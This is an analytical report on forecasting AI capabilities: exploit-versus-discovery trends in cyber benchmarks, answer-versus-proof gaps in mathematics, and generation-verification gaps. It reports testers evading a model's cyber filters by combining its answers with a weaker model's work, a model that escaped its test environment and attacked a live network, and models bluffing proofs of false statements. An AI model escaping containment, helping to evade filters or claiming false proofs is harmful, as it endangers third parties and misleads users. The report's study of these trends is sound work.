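The gap between the scores for triggering and exploiting flaws is smaller for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.8 on both Firefox and Windows. Mythos Preview triggered three more flaws than Opus 4.8 on each, but it exploited six more on Firefox and eight more on Windows. The samples are small, though. On Firefox, the gap is six flaws for Mythos Preview and nine for Opus 4.8. Exploiting still trails triggering on both kinds of software, and its score can never be higher because exploiting is a later step on the same flaws.

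Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, produced proofs of concept for 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could exploit 8. So in less than half a year, the score for exploiting flaws had passed Opus 4.5's score for reproducing them, though a gap between the two skills remained.

The gap also shows in cost, since an exploit cost roughly 16 times as much as a proof of concept. The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in total, or about $120 each, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An exploit was still cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time, and that price probably matters more to a defender than whether exploiting flaws ever becomes as easy as finding them.

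Reproducing a flaw from its published fix is easier than discovering an unknown one. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test measures discovery. The model gets a program with all known fixes applied and no hint about where the flaws are, and its grade ranges from causing a crash to taking complete control over what the program does next. In the September version, which had about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, the three newest models found flaws at almost the same rate, with Opus 5 finding one in 79.4% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. But Opus 5 took complete control of only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1.

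How much the gap between finding and exploiting flaws is closing on this test depends on the scale. From Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, it shrank from about 79 to 77 percentage points, which looks like almost no progress. In log-odds, it shrank by more than a fifth, from 6.7 to 5.2. Exploiting has not caught up on either scale. Catching up may be impossible on this test, because nobody knows how many of the flaws would give even a perfect attacker complete control.

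The leading skill's scores may also have reached the test's ceiling, since three models are within 1.3 points of one another. Anthropic has already dropped CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws, from its system card because it was saturated. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI could find no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Models may therefore still be getting better at finding flaws in ways that the tests no longer detect.

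Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI thinks the size of the advance in finding flaws is unclear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own software, and more searching would have uncovered more flaws even with an older model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence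 that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools they had used before. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Skill at exploiting flaws contributes to this, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

### What sixteen grades reveal

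A model that gets nine-tenths of the way to an exploit scores the same as one that can't start if the test gives credit only for a complete exploit. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, divides the work into 16 capabilities that a program can check. They range from reaching the faulty code, through increasing control of memory, to running any code the attacker wants. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's own sandbox on.

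Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and that no other model they ran achieved it on any. The other models' pass-or-fail scores are all zero, so they show no trend, but their graded scores differ. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models gained any control inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Someone with the graded scores could have seen in February that Opus 4.6 had passed a stage where earlier models were stuck.

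Small gains on each step can also produce a sudden jump in complete exploits. In an invented example, an exploit takes 16 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 74% of the time succeeds in 0.74¹⁶ of attempts, or 0.8%. If it improves to 98% per step, it succeeds in 72% of attempts. These overall rates are the Firefox success rates of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, respectively. The real task doesn't divide so neatly, but the arithmetic shows how a model can go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding without an equally large change in any single ability.

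A forecaster still can't predict the date by extrapolating the number of steps models complete, because the steps aren't equally hard. Cheng and colleagues describe escaping the V8 sandbox as a "capability cliff". Models could advance several steps in one release and then take another year to escape the sandbox.

ExploitGym is a larger benchmark, and models scored lower on it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions collected 898 known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. They give the model a flaw, an input that triggers it and two hours to write an exploit, with several common defences switched off. Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6. Both models sometimes exploited a different flaw from the one supplied, and including those cases raises the totals to 226 and 36.

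Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%. But the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow code execution under the default settings. If the true share is 65%, a perfect score would be about 584 tasks, and Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

A forecast based on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have depended heavily on the choice of test. Between the two models, exploiting improved by 5.8 log-odds on the Firefox test and by 2.5 on ExploitGym. This is probably partly because models can choose their target on the Firefox test, so a model that learns to exploit one good flaw can use it in nearly every trial. On ExploitGym, a model gets credit only for exploiting the flaw it is given.

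### When exploiting scores higher

The usual order can also reverse. On two benchmarks that score detecting and exploiting flaws separately, the best agents scored higher at exploiting than at detecting. BountyBench, from 2025, is built from flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in 2026, tests models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

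The reason is how the tasks are designed. BountyBench describes the flaw to an agent that has to exploit it, but an agent that has to detect it must search a whole system. EVMbench's exploiting task has the clear goal of taking money out of a contract, and the agent can see whether an attempt has worked and try again. Its detecting task scores the agent on how many of the flaws listed by human auditors it reports, so an agent that stops after finding one gets a low score.

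In Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1, which skill leads depends on which results are compared. In the OSS-Fuzz trials, the model started with nothing and had to find a flaw before exploiting it. It found one in 79% of trials and gained complete control in about 2%. In the Firefox trials, it started with a supply of crashes, could choose among them, and wrote an exploit 98% of the time. Exploiting therefore looks like the leading skill if the Firefox exploit rate is compared with the OSS-Fuzz discovery rate, but it lags far behind within OSS-Fuzz.

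The OSS-Fuzz order better indicates what a model can do on its own against unfamiliar software. The Firefox order more closely matches the situation of an attacker who already has a list of unpatched flaws. Every published fix adds to such a list.

### How steady is the trend?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber skills by time horizon. Its tasks require a model to both find and exploit a weakness in a target system, so the horizon measures the two skills together. The horizon can help forecast a threshold date, but not when one skill will catch up with the other.

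In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI tested the 4.7-month figure by refitting the trend with one model left out at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. That range doesn't account for a change in the trend or a different choice of tasks.

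A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. A horizon of eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings away. At 8 months per doubling, a model would reach it around the end of 2028. At 4.1 to 5.0 months, the range from leaving out single models, it would do so between June and October 2027. Yet Mythos Preview had already completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, before the middle of 2026, about a year before that four-month window began.

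Six tasks are too few to estimate the new horizon precisely, and the longest takes a human expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do, since they gain the most from using more tokens. On its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would improve with more.

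Results on those networks, called cyber ranges, also showed that a model can improve after its first test. A later version of Mythos Preview took over one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A plot with a single score for each model at its release date would miss such a gain.

The trend is even steeper for smart contracts. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators, a model tries to find flaws in contracts and take the money in a simulation, and its score is the total value it takes. In 2025, the benchmark's developers calculated a doubling time of 1.1 months and expected the trend to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version in May 2026, with 12 contracts that people had exploited since the start of the year. The doubling time was 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview took $35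 million in the simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model.

The plateau had not arrived, but it can't be far away on this version of the test. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, so a better model could add only the money that Mythos Preview left in them. At 0.7 months per doubling, the amount taken would pass $5 trillion within a year, which is as implausible as the marathon times that Whipp and Ward's lines produce. Money is also an uneven measure of skill, because contracts hold very different sums and a model can double its score by learning to exploit one rich contract. A plateau on SCONE-bench would show that the money had run out, but it would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

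### Who has the skill

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast that "Mythos-level models will become widely available in the next 6-12 months", or between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. They expected that developing exploits would take much less expertise as a result.

On one reading, the forecast came true within three weeks, before its window had opened, because on 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. But the public version has filters that send some requests, including cyber ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 in September and says that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, which ran without filters, Opus 4.8 exploited two Firefox flaws and no Windows flaws.

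The filters seem to work well, but not perfectly. One team of outside testers spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for known flaws from Fable 5.1, and never got a complete one from that model alone. In four sessions, they got a complete exploit by combining its harmless-looking answers with the work of a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much the same division in November. The filtered model is open to everyone, and organisations can apply for the version without those filters. As of early December, the forecast is right about the models but not yet, at least for Anthropic's, about the skill that made the forecast important. It has until May to come true for the skill as well, perhaps through another company's model.

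Claude Opus 5, released in July, is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but Anthropic describes it as "substantially behind Mythos 5 in its ability to exploit them". Its filters also treat the two skills differently, allowing users to search source code for flaws but blocking most help with exploits. For the public, part of the gap between finding and exploiting flaws therefore now results from Anthropic's decision. That part could persist after the underlying gap has closed. It could also disappear overnight if Anthropic changes its decision or someone gets around the filters, and trends in test scores can't predict either event.

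Without filters, models kept improving through the autumn. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic gave it ten runs per flaw, so it must have succeeded on at least 23 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21, but had only six runs per flaw. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI had planted no flaw in that range for the models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that the risks have changed.

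### What attackers have done with it

If attackers already had cheap exploits, we would expect them to use more flaws, and sooner. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports data on both from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which published vulnerabilities attackers have used. The number of vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number VulnCheck newly listed as exploited was only 10% higher. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

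The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, but the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. The large number of new vulnerabilities may explain part of the drop in the median, since having more recent flaws on the list tends to lower the average age at which attackers use them.

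Garrity also counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing, only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one. Garrity concludes that the impact so far is "real but modest" and that AI currently helps defenders more than attackers.

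These figures don't measure how often attackers use AI to write exploits. They show what happened to flaws that AI found, regardless of who wrote the exploit or how. They also end in June, when few people outside Anthropic's partner organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after publication. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

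Individual incidents are more informative than the totals. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from a US consultancy that works on cyber defence, lists a spying campaign in late 2025 that Anthropic described as almost entirely AI-run, and an incident in July 2026 in which a model discovered unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. The July incident is the clearest case of a model finding new flaws and exploiting them outside a test, although no attacker had directed it.

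The threshold date for dangerous exploiting therefore depends on who has the skill. For Anthropic and its partners, it was no later than April 2026, when Mythos Preview could produce exploits for a few thousand dollars each. For attackers in general, the exploitation records to June show no such date yet, but it would take months to show up in them.

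## Getting the right answer and proving it in mathematics

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) asks strong US high-school students for 15 answers, each a whole number from 0 to 999. Only the answers count, so a computer can mark the exam. The best contestants can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which sets six problems over two days and requires a written proof for each. Expert markers give each proof up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same format.

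A right answer can rest on a bad argument, because spotting a pattern is often much easier than showing that it always holds. Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asks for every positive whole number k that makes this expression a whole number for all positive n:

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even, so this case quickly rules out every odd k. For k = 2 and k = 4, the expression is a whole number for each of the few small values of n tried, which suggests the right answer, all even k. That answer would earn full marks in a contest marked only on answers. But the contestant hasn't proved that every even k works for every n, which is most of the difficulty.

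### Six new problems in March 2025

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Proof or Bluff?*, and none averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on that problem. They began testing within hours of the 2025 USAMO problems' release, so that the first models tested could not have seen the solutions. Each model tried every problem four times. Two of the four markers independently marked each solution. All four had been on their countries' IMO teams or reached the final stage of selection.

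Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or 25%. Seven other models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The researchers later added three newer models, and the best of these, a May version of DeepSeek's R1, scored 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the same month as the contest, and the researchers count it as available before the problems were public. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) puts the best model released before the contest at just under 5%, a figure that excludes Gemini.

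The same generation of models already rivalled top contestants on final answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that tests models on new mathematics contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, where the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%. On the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is also marked on answers, it scored 82.5%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of participants.

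For each failed proof, Petrov and colleagues recorded the first mistake and put it in one of four categories:

- **Logic:** the argument contained a fallacy or an unjustified leap. This was the most common failure.
- **Assumption:** the model relied on something unproven or false.
- **Creativity:** the whole strategy was wrong, often because the model repeated the same bad idea on every attempt.
- **Algebra or arithmetic:** the model miscalculated. Most models rarely did.

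Some failures looked like habits from tests that grade only the final answer. Models often checked small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. OpenAI's o3-mini dismissed essential steps as "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that don't seem to exist. On Problem 5, QwQ found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave 2 as its final answer. The researchers blame the training method, which rewards a model for a clearly marked final answer and does little to teach it whether its argument is valid.

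The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Exceptions included two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 said it could not produce a rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded, but users of these models had to check proofs that a student probably would not have handed in.

### How much of the gap came from harder problems

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the AIME and the USAMO differ by about 63 points, but the USAMO problems are also much harder. To measure how much requiring a proof lowers scores, graders have to mark both answers and proofs on the same problems.

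*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 5,000 proofs written by models, which 13 expert judges marked as correct or incorrect. For 112 MathArena problems with a final answer, the judges checked the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

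The gap in skill was large for o3 but small for Gemini, and some of Gemini's gap may have been marking error. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. If judges rejected 5% of Gemini's valid proofs, that would account for about half of its loss.

Most of the 63-point difference between Gemini's AIME and USAMO scores therefore probably came from harder problems. But the 8% can't simply be applied to the USAMO, because requiring a proof probably lowers scores more as problems get harder. On an easier problem, the calculation that produces the answer is often most of the proof, while on a problem like Problem 5 it is only a small part.

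The two models scored similarly on final answers, so a forecaster who saw only those scores could not have known that one was much further behind on proofs.

IMO-Bench, from Google DeepMind, tests answering, proving and grading separately. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 400 problems with short answers, 60 problems that require proofs, and 1,000 finished solutions for models to grade. The proof problems are split evenly into a basic set and an advanced set, which goes up to the hardest IMO level. Human experts marked the proofs.

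| Model | Right answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

Both Deep Think models scored higher on basic proofs than on answers, so which skill leads depends on how hard the proof problems are. The gap can also close quickly, as the table shows between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the IMO version of Deep Think, where the gap between answers and advanced proofs fell from 51 points to 14. It also fell in log-odds, from 2.3 to 0.7, so the narrowing doesn't depend on the scale.

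Grading was hard for all the models tested. The best grader, o3, assigned 54.0% of solutions to the correct category out of four, where guessing would get about 25%. The IMO version of Deep Think, which was by far the best at writing proofs, got 50.2% right.

IMO-Bench also casts doubt on scores from past contests. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that uses more computing power, scored 76.2% on the 2025 USAMO problems but 11.1% on 18 problems written for the benchmark. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting. A trend line that mixed new and familiar problems would overstate how fast proving improved.

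At research level, the two skills are related but far from interchangeable. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write problems from their own fields, most with follow-up questions that have a definite answer. On the 40 problems with both parts, answer scores and proof scores had a correlation of 0.51, so answer scores account for about a quarter (0.51²) of the variation in proof scores. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because inconsistent marking lowers it, and graders who marked the same proof gave it exactly the same score only 56% of the time. In an updated version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and completely solved an estimated 49% of the proof problems.

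### When proving caught up

In July 2025, four months after the poor USAMO results, an experimental model from Google and another from OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's proofs and three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of the announcements and reactions. Google's best score the year before was 28, from a more specialised system that took longer than the contest allows. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's 2025 model as a general-purpose reasoning model.

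Publicly available models were well behind. Balunovic and colleagues found that the best one scored just under 40% on the same IMO problems.

The problems also happened to suit the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that both models solved, and 50 to the one that neither solved. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The July results were therefore mainly an advance in reliability. Each model wrote five complete proofs, with a single submission for each.

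The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants, because a team that might not reliably win bronze could win gold if its leader gave it several days per problem or submitted only the best of six solutions. Other tests have the same elicitation problem, and neither company disclosed how much computing it used.

Results on later contests left much less room for doubt.

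| Date | Contests marked on answers | Contests marked on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 87.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025) | 25% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, USAMO 2025) |
| July 2025 | | 83% (Google and OpenAI, IMO 2025) |
| August 2025 | 95.0% (GPT-5, AIME 2025) | |
| December 2025 | | 86% (DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, Putnam 2025) |
| March 2026 | | 95.2% (GPT-5.4, USAMO 2026) |

The official jury of the Putnam, a contest for US undergraduates, marked the DeepSeek model's proofs. The model's score would have placed it among the top three human participants. Three models marked the proofs for the 2026 USAMO, and researchers then reviewed every solution by hand. GPT-5.5 later scored 98.2%.

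By the 2026 IMO, AI models could reach a gold-medal score cheaply. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, published by Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. Frontier models had already achieved perfect scores. A score of 30 would have missed gold in 2025, because the threshold changes from year to year.

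The time lag depends on what counts as catching up. If it means scoring as high on proofs as models had earlier scored on answers, the lag was seven months. GPT-5 got 95% of AIME answers right in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 got 95% on the USAMO in March 2026. GPT-5 came out after the 2025 AIME, so the problems may have been in its training data. If that raised its score, the true lag is shorter.

The lag can instead be measured between the dates when each skill reached a high human standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the top 1% of AIME participants in March 2025, and the experimental models won IMO gold four months later, in July. For models that outsiders could use, the lag was about nine months, ending with the Putnam in December. The human standards aren't equally demanding, since IMO contestants are already the best in their countries.

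The crossing date is less informative. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on answer contests and 98.2% on the USAMO, which requires proofs, so its proof score is now higher, but both tests are saturated. On a single set of problems, the proof score could never exceed the answer score, since a complete proof includes the answer.

The date when proving catches up also depends on which company's models are tracked. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the AIME but scored 47.0% on the USAMO, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%. Someone who followed only Anthropic's models would have concluded that proving still lagged far behind, although GPT-5.4 earned nearly full marks on the USAMO that same month.

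### The gap in research mathematics

On harder mathematics, AI models are still better at getting answers than at writing proofs that a computer can check. These proofs are written in a formal language, usually Lean, so that software can verify every step. In mid-2025, general models were much better at writing proofs in ordinary language than specialised models were at writing them in Lean. The Open Proof Corpus compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proved almost 83% of a set of problems from a Putnam benchmark, with the best specialised Lean model, which proved less than 19% of the full benchmark.

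*Beyond Benchmarks*, by Dekoninck and colleagues, tests models on questions from recent research papers. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% correctly but completed only 35.8% of the Lean proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer questions correctly (82.1%) but completed more of the proofs (47.2%). The two tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores reflects differences in question difficulty as well as skill. It also partly reflects how hard it is to write proofs in Lean, which a mathematician reading an ordinary proof would not require.

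The strongest systems can do much more than these averages suggest. GPT-5 solved one of IMProofBench's open research problems in December 2025. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checked version in Lean the next day.

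Bluffing has also become much rarer in some models. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. On the August 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said that it could not prove it in the other 91. But Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, still claims to prove false statements even though it can prove true ones. It scored between 40% and 54% on three monthly versions, below the 67% that a model would score by always declining to give a proof.

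### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected an olympiad gold to take longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) put the probability of a gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in the field put it at 8.6%.

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, made a bet on the same question. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Christiano put the probability of a gold between 2022 and 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano said a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, since Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and in 2025 neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved it.

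The round-up also quotes a series of median forecasts for the date of the first gold:

| Forecast made in | Median date for a gold medal |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The median forecast moved 17 years earlier in three years but was still a year too late. Even in 2025, traders on prediction markets considered a gold medal that year unlikely. Some forecasters were more optimistic, such as Mikhail Samin, who had bet in 2023 that a gold medal by 2027 was more than 70% likely.

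The proof scores could not have given a reliable date. In log-odds, a line through o3-mini (2% on the USAMO, released in January 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (25%, March) reaches 83%, the score needed for gold, in May 2025. A line through Gemini 2.5 Pro and the May version of R1 (30%) reaches it around the end of 2026. The true date, July 2025, falls between these dates, but the scores give no reason to trust one line over the other. Most of the earlier models' scores are little help because of floor effects.

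### Did the poor proof scores mislead anyone?

Petrov and colleagues reported the scores accurately but were too pessimistic about what would follow. They wrote that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that closing the gap would take substantial advances. In one sense those advances arrived, since OpenAI credited new techniques for training models on work that is hard to check, and Google trained Deep Think on more theorem-proving data. If the lag came from rewarding only final answers, changing the rewards could end it faster than any trend in earlier scores would suggest.

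Part of the improvement on contest problems came from better elicitation, without new training. Researchers at UCLA got a gold-level result on the 2025 IMO from Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it write a proof, check it and revise it. When Luong and colleagues tested the same procedure, it raised Gemini's score from 33.3% to 52.4% on the 2025 USAMO, but only from 15.9% to 17.5% on their 18 hard new problems.

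The evidence that the paper misled forecasters is weak. The median forecast was already too late in July 2024, eight months before the paper appeared, so the doubts reflected in the markets in 2025 could have carried over from before the paper.

At least one reader drew a better conclusion from the same results. A March 2025 Epoch AI article said that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of the USAMO problems, and that minor improvements could probably get them there. The article based this judgement on an examination of what the models could do on the problems. o3-mini had the lowest score of the 11 models that Petrov and colleagues tested.

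## Recognising a right answer and producing one

Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. A sudoku takes minutes to solve and seconds to check, and people often recognise a name they could not recall. If the same holds for AI models, they should be able to judge answers before they can produce them, which would make checking the leading skill and producing the lagging one.

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. If a model is better at checking, it can improve its answers by writing several and keeping the best, and developers can train it on the ones it keeps. A model that is better at producing may write a good answer and still be unable to tell it from a bad one.

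Either skill can lead in AI models. In experiments with invented facts, every model learned to recognise the facts before it could state them. But GPT-4 wrote a story and then failed a simple question about it, and the model that wrote the best olympiad proofs in 2025 was not the best at grading them.

### Early measurements

The early studies used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. The studies still show how much the gap depends on the task and the method of measurement.

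*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared three abilities in five OpenAI models of increasing capability. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

- **Generator:** the model writes an answer.
- **Discriminator:** the model judges whether an answer has a flaw.
- **Critique:** the model describes the flaw in words.

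To put these abilities on one scale, the researchers measured how much each improved the model's answers. The generator's score was the average quality of a single answer. For the discriminator, the researchers had the model write two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, they had the model criticise both answers and kept the one whose criticism people judged less serious. Even a perfect judge would win only 75% of comparisons with a single answer, because half the time it would pick that same answer and tie. The useful range is therefore 50% to 75%.

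Using the discriminator or critiques to choose an answer worked better than taking a single answer, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. On summaries, both advantages may have grown slightly with model size. The gap between discriminating and critiquing showed no trend with size, so larger models still seemed to detect flaws that they did not explain. Among the artificial tasks, discriminating did better on logic puzzles, while critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension.

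A discriminator can also be right for the wrong reason. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise whose writing style an answer imitates and guess that this person's answers tend to have flaws. Some of the gap between discriminating and critiquing may therefore not come from flaws the model knows about but doesn't explain. The human judgements were also unreliable, since people found flaws in 54% of the model's answers when working alone and in 78% when they could see its critiques.

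Two years later, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. If J is the share of answers that are right:

gap = J(after filtering) − J(before filtering)

relative gap = gap / (1 − J(before filtering))

For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and scored each one, and the researchers dropped those with low scores. The relative gap is the share of the model's errors that this filtering removes, averaged over questions.

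On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models got some answers right but gained nothing from nearly every method of checking them. The gap here is the accuracy a model gains when its answers are filtered by checking, and the relative gap is that gain divided by the model's original error rate. With certain methods, such as asking the model to reason and then give a mark out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the gap in percentage points did not. Suppose filtering raises one model from 60% to 68% and a stronger one from 90% to 95%. The gap is smaller for the stronger model, at 5 points rather than 8, but the relative gap is larger, at 50% rather than 20%. A forecaster could therefore conclude from the same scores that producing right answers is catching up with recognising them or falling further behind, depending on which measure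 they use.

The benefit of checking depended as much on the type of task as on the size of the model. On small sudoku puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 2% and gained nothing from checking its own answers. The 72-billion version solved 9%, and filtering raised this to 26%. So although sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, checking didn't help until the model could do it. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one percentage point, though the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggested that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, in which case checking adds very little.

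### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, so ordinary trivia can't show how a gap arises. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten ways and trained eight open models on the sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

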